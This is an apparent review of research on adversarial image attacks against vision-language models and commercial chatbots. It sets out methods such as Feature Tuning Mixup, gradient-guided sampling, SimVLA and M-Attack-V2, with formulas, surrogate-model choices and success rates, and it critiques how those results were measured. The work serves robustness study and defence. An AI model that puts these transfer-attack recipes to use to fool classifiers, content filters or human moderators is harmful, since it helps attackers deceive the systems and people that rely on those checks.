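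Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested both goals on four open models. They used 1,000 ImageNet photos, 50 steps per attack and a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. A small language model then compared one-sentence descriptions of the images. The untargeted attack changed the meaning of the description for 93% to 99.8% of images, depending on the model. (They give no rate for unattacked images, so some of these changes may have nothing to do with the perturbation.)

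The targeted attack, which tried to make each photo look like another randomly chosen one, did much worse. It succeeded on 41% of images for Granite-Vision, 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the budget raised Qwen2.5-VL's rate to 25% but didn't raise Phi-3.5-Vision's. Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust on this test. However, the untargeted attack easily disrupted the same model, so the search for a targeted perturbation may instead have gotten stuck.

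Encoder-only attacks take much less computing time. Zini and colleagues needed about 100 seconds to attack an image for Qwen2.5-VL through the encoder, while an attack through the full model had not succeeded after 20 minutes. Full-model attacks can be more effective, however. In a test by Mei and colleagues, the strongest full-model attack reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about text in images from 37.1% to zero, in an estimated 37.8 hours. The encoder-only attack reduced it to 10.1% in 6.7 hours.

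### Early tests on object classification

*On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2023) compared multimodal language models with their own encoders on the same attacked images. It appeared at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, in 2024. The three models it covered are now old: LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, and BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, which use a similar encoder, EVA-CLIP.

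All the attacks were untargeted and used only the encoder. For example, an attack on a photo of a sheep reduced the image's similarity to the text "a photo of a sheep" relative to the other labels. Cui and colleagues used PGD, a variant called APGD that adjusts its own step size, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small perturbation instead of using a fixed per-pixel limit. They ran PGD and APGD with a normal limit of 8/255 and a strong limit of 0.2 (51/255), at which the perturbation is obvious to a person.

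In the classification test, each model was asked to name the main object in a photo from the COCO dataset. The answer was put into the phrase "a photo of …", and the text encoder matched this phrase to the closest label on a fixed list. The table shows the accuracy before and after the PGD attack.

| Model | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 89.2% | 31.0% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.5% | 48.3% | 22.6% |
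| EVA-CLIP alone | 94.1% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| BLIP2 | 86.5% | 28.6% | 3.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 89.9% | 21.1% | 3.7% |

The language model gives little protection here. LLaVA-1.5 keeps more of its accuracy than CLIP, but the attack targeted CLIP's comparison between image and text, which LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use. The later results on patch vectors suggest that an attack better suited to LLaVA-1.5 would have lowered its accuracy further.

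An attack that fools an image encoder's own classification does not always fool the model built on it. The strong setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0.04%, but LLaVA-1.5 still got 77.1% right. This attack can stop as soon as a wrong label scores slightly higher than the right one, so it probably changed CLIP's ranking of the labels without changing the features very much.

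The attacks degraded free-form descriptions as badly as classification. Cui and colleagues had each model caption a photo, then checked whether the caption in the collection closest to the model's belonged to that photo. With PGD at 8/255, the share of correct matches fell from 36.6% to 13.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 37.8% to 1.9% for InstructBLIP.

### When the question is about something else

The attacks were less effective when Cui and colleagues asked the models specific questions. On VQA v2, a large set of questions about photos, PGD at 8/255 reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 78.4% to 64.4%. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions with accompanying images, accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 68.8%. As Cui and colleagues point out, the text of a ScienceQA question is often enough to answer it, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model interpreted the attacked image.

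An attack also seems to affect mostly the answers to questions about the object it targets. After an attack on a photo of a white cockatoo, LLaVA-1.5 described the picture as a painting of a forest with strange creatures, and when asked what animal it was, answered "Human". It still correctly said that the animal was white and that palm trees showed the location to be tropical. Across VQA v2, accuracy fell most for questions like "what animal" or "what room", and least for those starting with words like "is", "has" or "can".

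This fits their explanation, but guessing could also explain it. Questions that start with "is" or "can" usually have a yes-or-no answer, and a model that can't see the image will still get many of those right by guessing. So an equally effective attack would lower accuracy less on these questions.

The POPE results show how much this matters. With PGD, the accuracies were:

| Model | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 51/255 |
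|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 59.0% |
| BLIP2 | 77.1% | 62.7% | 55.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 82.8% | 64.6% | 52.2% |

At the larger budget, InstructBLIP loses 37% of its accuracy on POPE, compared with 96% on classification. Because random guessing scores 50% on POPE, the 37% loss shrinks the model's lead over guessing from 32.8 points to 2.2, which destroys nearly all of its ability to do the task. Even at 8/255, it loses more than half of that lead.

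Cui and colleagues also targeted a one-sentence description of each photo, written by LLaVA-1.5, rather than the objects in the POPE questions. If a question was about a chair in the background and the description mentioned only a woman and her dog, the attack was not specifically optimized to hide the chair from the model. An attacker who knows the question can directly target the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no".

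### Adding a description to the prompt

Cui and colleagues then gave the models more context. They had LLaVA-1.5 write a one-sentence description of each object class and added the description of the correct class to the question about the photo. Under PGD attacks at 8/255, this raised accuracy from 48.3% to 73.6% for LLaVA-1.5, from 28.6% to 87.5% for BLIP2, and from 21.1% to 66.9% for InstructBLIP.

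The problem is that the prompt now reveals the answer. Under strong APGD, BLIP2 scored 98.4%, slightly more than the 97.7% it scored with the same hints on clean photos, even though its encoder's accuracy had dropped to 0.01%. Cui and colleagues suspect that BLIP2 and InstructBLIP were using only the description. That would help with a badly damaged image, but it would be dangerous if the description were wrong.

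A second method, which Cui and colleagues call query decomposition, avoids telling the model which description is correct. The tester picks 20 candidate labels, including the right one, then describes each object in a separate question and asks whether it is present. The label with the highest confidence is the model's answer. On clean COCO photos, LLaVA-1.5 scored 98.4% with this method and 87.5% with the plain question. After PGD at 8/255, it scored 65.3% and 48.3%. On ImageNet, the scores were 90.6% and 28.1% on clean images, and 58.5% and 10.3% after the attack.

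Some of this improvement comes from making the task easier, since choosing among 20 labels is much simpler than naming an ImageNet category unprompted, as the clean scores show. The relative loss also shrinks, from 45% to 34% on COCO and from 63% to 35% on ImageNet, so the method may offer some real protection. But Cui and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the method and optimizes the image against those 20 questions.

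### The 2025 comparison of LLaVA and Llama

In December 2025, Fox and colleagues published a comparison of LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision in which they attacked the full models instead of just the encoders. Llama 3.2 Vision has a larger encoder and feeds image features into the language model through extra attention layers. They drew 500 questions from VQA v2 and ran untargeted PGD at six perturbation budgets, with 5 to 30 steps.

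The table gives the accuracies at five of those budgets and the drop as a share of the clean accuracy, which is calculated here from the reported figures.

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5 | Relative loss | Llama 3.2 Vision | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.4% | | 42.8% | |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 8% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 10% | 33.0% | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 12% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 23% | 37.4% | 13% |
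| 255/255 | 51.4% | 41% | 31.4% | 25% |

(For the last budget, Fox and colleagues had to restart the run with a new sample, on which Llama's clean accuracy was 41.6%.)

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama appeared more robust, particularly at large budgets, because its accuracy never fell by more than 10.4 points. But Llama gave far fewer right answers before the attack. Relative to its clean accuracy, it lost more than LLaVA-1.5 at 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, the budgets at which a perturbation might go unnoticed. Its clean score is also suspiciously low, since Meta reports 75.2% on the same benchmark. Fox and colleagues think the prompt format, image processing or generation settings probably caused the low score. A comparison with a model that isn't working properly is weak evidence about which design is safer.

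There are also signs that the attack itself was weak. Llama's accuracy was higher at 128/255 than at 8/255, although every perturbation allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one. With 500 questions, the difference could be partly chance, but an effective attack should show a clear drop in accuracy as the budget grows. At 255/255, the attacker can change any pixel to any value, and so could replace the photo with a completely different picture. Even then, LLaVA-1.5 gave the correct answer for the original photo 51.4% of the time.

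Some of those answers may only look right because of lenient scoring. Fox and colleagues accepted any answer that contained a human answer or was contained in one. For example, if a human answered "no", the reply "snow" would count as correct.

The encoder-only attack by Mei and colleagues reduced the same LLaVA-1.5 version's accuracy on VQA v2 from 75.6% to 41.5% at 2/255. That is a drop of 34 points, compared with 7 points for Fox and colleagues at the same budget. The studies used different samples and scoring rules, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Mei and colleagues used 100 steps, while Fox and colleagues used 5. Anyone with full access to the model could also run the encoder-only attack, so the 7-point drop greatly understates the worst case.

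### From open models to closed ones

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that perturbations can also inflate the scores multimodal language models give when judging whether an image matches a text.

In all these experiments, the attacker has the weights of the model, or at least of its encoder. Zini and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since an attacker could prepare images on an open model and use them against any system with the same encoder. That is a real danger for a company that builds a content filter on a downloaded model. The implications for GPT-4o or Gemini are less clear, and Zini and colleagues leave transfer between models to future work.

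Mei and colleagues tested whether their perturbations transferred to models with other encoders, and on some of these models the perturbations lost most of their effect. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those written by people. Perturbations computed on CLIP at 8/255 reduced LLaVA-1.5's score from 115.5 to 3.7. Similar perturbations reduced the score of Qwen-VL, which has a different and larger CLIP-style encoder, only from 138.5 to 131.2, even at 16/255. MiniGPT-4's score fell from 96.7 to 55.2. Perturbations computed on a robustly trained version of CLIP transferred considerably better.

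An attack that makes LLaVA-1.5 useless may therefore barely affect another open model, or may cut its score almost in half. For a closed model whose encoder is unknown, the only way to measure the attack's effect is to test the model on the adversarial images.

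## Yes-or-no tests of commercial models

Researchers have used transfer attacks to test whether perturbed images change the yes-or-no answers of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They can learn very different things from an answer depending on whether the question names the target label or the true label.

### Getting a "yes" to the wrong label

The clearest test of a targeted attack is in the appendix of *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*. The surrogate was ViT, a conventional classifier that picks one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels and does not process text. The attack took 300 steps of up to 2/255 each, within a perturbation budget of 16/255.

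Feature Tuning Mixup tries to make perturbations transfer better by sabotaging the surrogate while the attack is running. If the perturbation still produces the target label despite the sabotage, it is more likely to work on a network it has never met. The method solves

$$\min_{x_{adv}}\ \max_{\Delta z}\ L\left(F(x_{adv};\Delta z),\, y_t\right),$$

where $F$ is the surrogate, $y_t$ is the target label, and $L$ is low when the target label gets a high score. The attacker changes the image to lower $L$, while a set of disturbances $\Delta z$ inside the network changes to raise it.

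At each step, the program randomly resizes and pads the image and runs it through the surrogate. It adds a disturbance to the features $z_k$ at each chosen layer $k$:

$$\bar z_k = z_k + \beta\,\|z_k\|\,\frac{\Delta z_k}{\|\Delta z_k\|}.$$

With β = 0.01, the disturbance is 1% of the size of the features. The program then picks about a tenth of these layers at random and blends in features from other, unaltered photos:

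$$z'_k = (1-\alpha_k)\odot \bar z_k + \alpha_k \odot z^c_k.$$

Here $z^c_k$ holds the features of the other photo, and the mixing shares $\alpha_k$ are random numbers between 0 and 0.75. A single backward pass gives the gradients for the image and the disturbances. The attack then moves the image a step towards the target label and the disturbances in the selected layers a step away from it.

The version in the chatbot test attacks two copies of ViT at once, each with its own disturbances. It makes ViT itself assign the target label to 96% of images and takes 3.8 seconds per image on one graphics card.

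The researchers picked 100 images at random from a standard set of 1,000 and asked each model, "Is this image a photo of {target label}? Yes or No?" The counts are theirs, but the 95% Wilson intervals were calculated for this report.

| Model | Refused | Uncertain | Failed | Succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0 | 1 | 52 | 47 | 38–57% |
| Llama 3.2 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 43 | 34–53% |
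| Claude 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 54 | 45 | 36–55% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 73 | 27 | 19–36% |

The paper calls all four models commercial, but anyone can download Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2. Only Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o are closed, and the paper doesn't specify their versions.

Claude 3.5 accepted the wrong label for 45 of the 100 images, even though the perturbations came from a classifier with a fixed list of labels and were computed without any knowledge of Claude's vision encoder. The same appendix describes a variant of the method in which one copy of the surrogate receives the image with its pixel values halved. This variant takes about the same time and had a higher success rate on all 14 of the other conventional classifiers in the comparison, but the researchers didn't try it on the chatbots.

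GPT-4o accepted the target label less often than the other three models. Its acceptance rate was 18 percentage points lower than Claude 3.5's, with an interval of roughly 5 to 31 points if the two samples are treated as independent. Both models received the same 100 images, so the samples aren't quite independent, and a proper comparison would need each model's answer for each image. The differences among the other three models could easily be due to chance.

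The paper gives no clean-image baseline, but correcting for one would probably change the results only slightly. Most of the target labels are unrelated to the photo. Even if the models accepted 5% of the target labels on clean images, the corrected rates would be 42% for Claude 3.5 and 23% for GPT-4o. If the attack had no effect, GPT-4o would have to accept about a quarter of all wrong labels to produce its result, which would make it useless as a classifier.

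A more serious alternative explanation is that the perturbation, a faint, strange texture over the image, makes the model more likely to answer "yes" for any label, not just the target. Asking about a third label, neither true nor target, could have ruled this out. If GPT-4o rejected "teapot" for the same images it accepted as "bullet train", that would show the attack had moved the images towards a bullet train.

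The researchers also never asked about the true label, so the attack could have replaced it on anywhere from 0 to 45% of images for Claude 3.5 and 0 to 27% for GPT-4o.

### Getting a "no" to the true label

Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. They asked about the true label because their attack was untargeted and so had no target label. The budget was again 16/255, but they computed each perturbation on three conventional classifiers at once (ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and a version of ViT).

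Their method is called gradient-guided sampling, or GGS. It builds on MI-FGSM, a ten-step attack that carries over part of each step's direction to the next so that the path doesn't zigzag. Before every step, GGS computes the gradient at 20 points near the current image $x_{t-1}$ and averages them. Earlier methods choose such points at random. GGS places each one in the direction of the gradient it has just computed, at a random distance:

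$$\hat x_i = x_{t-1} + |\tilde p|\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\tilde g_{i-1}).$$

Here $\tilde g_{i-1}$ is the previous gradient and $\tilde p$ is random noise of up to twice the perturbation budget. The aim is to find an image where the surrogate's error is high throughout a neighbourhood, not just at one point. A wide region of high error is more likely than a narrow peak to overlap with a region where another model is also wrong. In a test on eight other conventional classifiers, replacing random points with guided ones raised the average success rate from 64% to 80%.

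Niu and colleagues gave each chatbot an image and its true label and told it to return a 1 if they matched and a 0 if they didn't, plus a confidence score from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of images that got a 1. The last column gives the drop in that share from clean images to GGS images, divided by the share for clean images.

| Model | Clean | MI-FGSM | PGN | GGS | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
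| GPT-4o | 77.1% | 77.0% | 56.2% | 43.1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 77.3% | 49.0% | 37.8% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.6% | 81.8% | 69.6% | 61.1% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.9% | 76.5% | 64.1% | 55.7% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 61.0% | 45.1% | 40.0% | 41% |

(PGN is the best of the eight older attacks in the comparison.)

The clean row makes this a much better test than most because it shows how often each model rejects the label without an attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected the label on 60% of the images attacked with GGS, but it had already rejected it on 32% of the untouched images, so the attack did not cause all of those rejections. The last column is a lower bound on the share of accepted labels that the attack caused the model to reject, because any image that went from a 0 to a 1 would offset one that went from a 1 to a 0.

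These figures are also more precise. The image set has 1,000 photos, and if each model was tested on all of them, as the decimals suggest, the margin of error on each percentage is about 3 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash clearly held up better than the other three models, and GPT-4o mini did worst.

MI-FGSM fooled each of its three surrogates on more than 98% of images but lowered GPT-4o's score by only 0.1 points. A tester who used only this attack would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o was immune to transfer attacks.

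The prompt makes it plausible that the models were simply rejecting images that looked noisy. It described the model as "a strict image classification expert system", allowed a 1 only if the image completely matched the label, and required an answer even for a blank picture. A model that couldn't make out the image had no way to indicate this and presumably returned a 0. The strict wording may also be why Claude rejected so many clean photos.

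But the pattern of the noise evidently matters as well as the amount, since MI-FGSM images with the same budget had little effect on GPT-4o. Niu and colleagues also measured how much four of the stronger attacks distort an image, using versions computed on ResNet-50. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of distortion, was between 28.1 and 28.6 decibels for all four, so the images were about equally degraded. Yet GPT-4o accepted the true label on 56% to 60% of images for three of the attacks and on only 43% for GGS.

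GPT-4o's apparent advantage over Claude 3.5 also disappears in this test. In the first test, GPT-4o was clearly harder to trick into accepting a wrong label. Here, both models rejected a little over 40% of the true labels they had accepted before the attack. The two results are compatible because the tests used different attacks, surrogates and prompts, but the first test doesn't show that GPT-4o is more robust than Claude 3.5 in general.

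*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) shares two authors with the earlier Feature Tuning Mixup and presents another untargeted attack. The attack computes each perturbation on a conventional classifier. It moves the four corners of the image by random amounts, as if someone had taken the photo from a different angle, and looks for a perturbation that works from all these angles. The paper reports that the attack outperforms earlier transfer attacks on both multimodal models and conventional classifiers. As with any untargeted attack, a "no" to "dog" would not show whether the model has mistaken the dog for a cat or just can't tell what it is.

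There seems to be no count of Gemini 1.5's yes-or-no answers about a target label. Niu and colleagues found that an attack can make Gemini reject what is in the photo. Whether an attack can make it accept something that isn't there is a separate and harder question.

### When the attack also rewrites the caption

The closed models discussed so far all date from 2024. Ren and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, in versions from March and April 2026. They gave each model an image and a caption and asked whether the two matched. Their attack, SimVLA, got GPT-5.5 to answer "mismatch" for 45% of the pairs with an image perturbation of just 2/255.

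The trouble is that SimVLA changes the caption as well as the image. It first covers each word of the caption in turn and uses ALBEF, an open image-and-text model, to find which word matters most for the link between the caption and the photo. It uses the language model BERT to generate replacements for that word and picks the one that makes the caption fit the photo worst. It then perturbs the image in ten small steps that push the photo's features away from those of the new caption, leaving out the caption's least relevant word for this stage. The chatbot receives the perturbed image with the rewritten caption.

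Suppose the photo shows a dog with a ball, and the caption "a dog plays with a ball" becomes "a cat plays with a ball". A model that isn't fooled should answer "mismatch", but SimVLA counts that answer as a successful attack. The prompt instructs the model to answer "mismatch" when a main object is clearly absent. If every replacement changed the caption's meaning this much, a perfect model would have an "attack success rate" of 100%.

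Not every replacement will do that, since some will be near-synonyms or minor details, and the prompt tells the model to overlook small differences. But Ren and colleagues limited only the number of words replaced, to one, and not the meaning of the new word. They report an average similarity of 0.95 between the old words and the new ones, but similarity scores of this kind are often high for words that appear in the same contexts, such as "dog" and "cat". People would still need to check whether the new captions are true.

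The table gives the share of "mismatch" answers for SimVLA and three earlier attacks (SGA, DRA and SA-AET), which also change both the image and the caption. All four attacks used photos and captions from the Flickr30k dataset, with 1,000 pairs per attack for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and 5,000 for the other models.

| Model | SGA | DRA | SA-AET | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 50.3% | 52.3% | 68.8% |
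| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.6% | 51.1% | 51.4% | 70.6% |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 91.1% | 90.1% | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69.0% | 61.5% | 62.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68.6% | 61.6% | 61.4% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 32.9% | 18.1% | 18.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.4% | 22.9% | 22.7% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 32.2% | 31.5% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.0% | 19.6% | 19.2% | 45.2% |

Ren and colleagues do not report how often each chatbot answers "mismatch" for the original photo with the original caption, the original photo with the new caption, or the perturbed photo with the original caption. A reader would need these rates to interpret the numbers. Their absence is a particular problem for LLaVA-Mistral-7B, which answered "mismatch" at least 90% of the time under every attack, because it might be rejecting nearly every caption it gets.

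Ren and colleagues do separate the two changes in another task, text retrieval, where a model looks for the right caption for a photo. An attack succeeds if a caption that ranked first before the attack no longer does. The table shows how often three older attacks, computed on ALBEF with the same limits of one word and 2/255, succeed on three other open models.

| What the attack changes | TCL | CLIP (ViT) | CLIP (CNN) |
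|---|---|---|---|
| Image only (PGD) | 3.7% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| Caption only (BERT-Attack) | 12.8% | 29.2% | 32.6% |
| Both (Sep-Attack) | 18.6% | 29.8% | 32.2% |

Perturbing the image as well as the caption made almost no difference for either version of CLIP, but it added about six points for TCL, which has a similar design to ALBEF. Ren and colleagues note that text attacks contribute more than image attacks in this setting.

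SimVLA's image perturbation is more sophisticated than plain PGD, so its images may contribute more. On the ViT version of CLIP, raising the image budget from 1/255 to 2/255 lifted the success rate from 48% to 53%, and a budget of 16/255 brought it to 72%. Replacing a second word, with the image budget still at 2/255, raised the rate from 53% to 69%. The image perturbation clearly helps in retrieval, but at the small budget used in the chatbot test, replacing one more word helped much more than doubling the pixel change.

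The ranking of the attacks also suggests that the chatbots were mostly reacting to the captions. SA-AET beats SGA by 5 to 10 points on the three models in the retrieval table, but SGA beats SA-AET by 7 to 25 points on the GPT models. If misleading image features caused the "mismatch" answers, it would be odd for the attack that transfers better to do so much worse. A simpler explanation is that SGA tends to choose more obviously wrong words. Comparing the two attacks' rewritten captions would show whether it does.

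Ren and colleagues conclude that the GPT-5 series is more robust than GPT-4.1. That may be true, but a lower "attack success rate" could also mean that a model is more tolerant of a wrong word or worse at detecting it. GPT-5 nano has a lower rate than GPT-5 mini with all four attacks, yet the smallest model in the family is unlikely to be the hardest to fool. More likely, GPT-5 mini is better at detecting wrong captions.

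Comparing SimVLA's 45% with the 27% for GPT-4o in the Feature Tuning Mixup test therefore doesn't show that newer models are more vulnerable. The 27% consists of answers that are almost certainly wrong, while the 45% includes both wrong and right answers in unknown proportions. It is still unknown how far image perturbations alone can change the yes-or-no answers of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

### Asking several questions about the same image

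A tester could easily fill the gaps in these tests by preparing three versions of each of 100 photos: one clean, one attacked, and one with random noise as strong as the attack. For each version, the tester would ask about the true label, the target label and an unrelated label, using an unaltered question and a separate conversation for each.

The answers about the true and target labels would show whether the attack added the target or replaced the true label with it. The third label would show whether the model had started saying yes to everything, and the noisy version would show whether poor image quality alone explained its answers. The test takes 900 short queries per model, which is practical given that Ren and colleagues sent 4,000 pairs each to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

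## Tests that ask commercial models to describe the image

Most of the evidence about closed models comes from tests with a simpler prompt, "Describe this image". The attacker takes two photos, say one of a dog and one of a child eating cake, and perturbs the dog photo so that a chatbot describes the child instead. A language model usually grades how similar the chatbot's descriptions of the two images are. The test needs no list of labels, so researchers can run it on thousands of images, but they learn less about any single label than they would from a yes-or-no question.

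### From Bard to GPT-4o

Dong, Chen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023). They computed perturbations on open surrogate models and sent the altered images to four chatbots. The attack succeeded on 22% of the images with Bard, 26% with Bing Chat, 45% with GPT-4V and 86% with ERNIE Bot. According to Li and colleagues, Bard rejected another 5% of the images.

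The attack was untargeted, so Dong and colleagues counted any description that got the main object wrong as a success. When Li and colleagues used the same method, SSA-CWA, to make models describe a chosen target photo instead of the actual image, it succeeded on only 9% of images with GPT-4o, 4% with Gemini 2.0 and 5% with Claude 3.5. AttackVLM never succeeded on more than 2%.

Li and colleagues examined the perturbations that had failed and found them spread almost evenly over the image, with no clear details from the target photo. They designed M-Attack to put such details into the perturbation. At the same budget of 16/255, it succeeded on 95% of 100 images against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5.

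### Matching the features of another photo

M-Attack pushes the perturbed image's vector towards the target photo's vector, without using a text label. This idea comes from AttackVLM, which had worked better with a target photo than with a target text. M-Attack adds random crops and several surrogate models.

At each step, the program cuts a random rectangle out of the perturbed image, covering between half and all of its area, and another out of the target photo. It enlarges both to full size and runs them through every surrogate. Over all possible crops, the attack tries to solve

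$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,t}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\Big(f_j\big(s(x+\delta)\big),\ f_j\big(t(x_{\text{tar}})\big)\Big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x_{\text{tar}}$ is the target photo, $s$ and $t$ are the random crops, and $f_j$ is the vector from the $j$-th of $m$ surrogates. In practice, the program draws one pair of crops per step and takes 300 steps of at most 1/255 each.

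Cropping matters because an attacker who always compares whole images can exploit quirks of the surrogates. Without cropping, Li and colleagues' perturbed images came closest to the target photos in the surrogates' vector space but transferred worst to the commercial models. With cropping, the perturbed image has to resemble the target across many crops, so the perturbation can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

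The crops also have to be fairly large. With crops of 10% to 40% of the image, the success rate fell from 95% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 26% to zero on Claude 3.5. (The 26% is lower than the 29% above because this test used a different step size.) Cropping the target photo was almost unnecessary.

### Why the choice of surrogates matters

M-Attack uses three versions of CLIP that divide the image into patches 14, 16 and 32 pixels wide. Li and colleagues found that the versions with small patches contribute fine details, while the one with large patches preserves overall shapes. Replacing the three with a single surrogate model reduced success rates by about 40%.

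Which surrogates an attack needs also depends on the commercial model it targets. Without the surrogate with 14-pixel patches, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 66%. Without the one with 32-pixel patches, the rate was still 91% on GPT-4o but only 3% on Claude 3.5.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) explored this further in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* while developing M-Attack-V2, a successor from the same group. They computed perturbations on pairs of surrogates with the same patch size, then on a mixture of four. One pair came from DINOv2, a family of encoders trained on images without text.

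| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP models, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two DINOv2 models, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP models, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP models, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Four CLIP models, mixed patches | 99% | 67% | 97% |

Claude 3.7 was about as easy to mislead as Gemini 2.5 Pro when the attack used the right pair of surrogates. A tester who had only the first two pairs would have concluded that Claude 3.7 was extremely robust. M-Attack's low success rate on Claude 3.5 may also have been due to its choice of surrogates.

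Zhao and colleagues used these results to choose their four surrogates, so they relied on feedback from commercial models to design the attack, even though creating an individual perturbation requires none. The success rates on these three models are therefore probably a little too high. The attack is no less realistic, though, because a real attacker could easily choose surrogates the same way.

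### Averaging over crops

M-Attack-V2 also fixes a problem with M-Attack's random crops. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients of successive steps had a cosine similarity close to zero, although one would expect the gradients of heavily overlapping crops to push the shared pixels in similar directions. The surrogates cut each crop into a fixed grid of patches, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. Much of each step therefore undoes the previous one or fails to build on it.

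The solution is to average the gradients of several crops before each step. If a single crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$, and the crop-specific parts of the gradients have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, then for $K$ crops

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\right) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

With ten crops and no correlation, the variance drops to a tenth of its original value. With a correlation of 0.2, it can stay as high as 28%, and even an unlimited number of crops might not reduce it below 20%. Zhao and colleagues use ten crops and see only modest gains from using more.

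Randomly cropping the target photo causes another problem. If a crop removes the child and leaves the cake, the attack briefly aims at a picture of a cake. M-Attack-V2 therefore crops the target only slightly and adds two similar photos from a large collection as extra targets with a lower weight. It also carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps.

### Results on GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and other recent models

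Zhao and colleagues tested both attacks on six commercial models at a budget of 16/255. They used the same lenient threshold for success as Li and colleagues, a similarity grade of 0.3. They then repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of photos on every model except Claude.

| Model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
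| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | | |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

Coincidental matches explain very little of this. In the same tests, AttackVLM's success rate on these models was between 0% and 5%, which is a rough baseline for a perturbation that does almost nothing.

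The 100-pair figures are less reliable than they look. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhao and colleagues report M-Attack-V2 success rates of 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra, and 58% and 72% on GPT-6 Luna, for what seem to be the same settings. The gap between 58% and 76% on Luna is larger than chance would usually produce with 100 pairs. The models' replies vary between attempts, and providers update their models, but Zhao and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The 1,000-pair results are more reliable and still put M-Attack-V2 well ahead of M-Attack on the three GPT models.

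Using more surrogates also helped. When Zhao and colleagues added a DINOv2 encoder and InternVL3-1B, a small open multimodal language model, the success rate on 100 pairs rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. Removing one of the four CLIP models then made no real difference on Astra (74%) but lowered the rate on Sol to 62%. So adding a surrogate doesn't always improve the attack, and the best combination differs even between two models from the same company.

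The main results depend heavily on the perturbation limit of 16/255. At 8/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of images with the three GPT models, 69% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 98% with Grok 4.7. At 4/255, it succeeded on only 13% to 20% with the GPT models and Gemini, but 57% with Grok.

Perturbations of that size are often visible to someone who looks for them. Zhao and colleagues asked people to sort a mix of perturbed and clean photos. At 16/255, people identified 42% of the perturbed photos and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they identified 27% and wrongly flagged 7%. The paper emphasizes the 58% that people missed at 16/255, which is fair for a casual viewer, but a moderator who suspected an image would have a decent chance of spotting the pattern.

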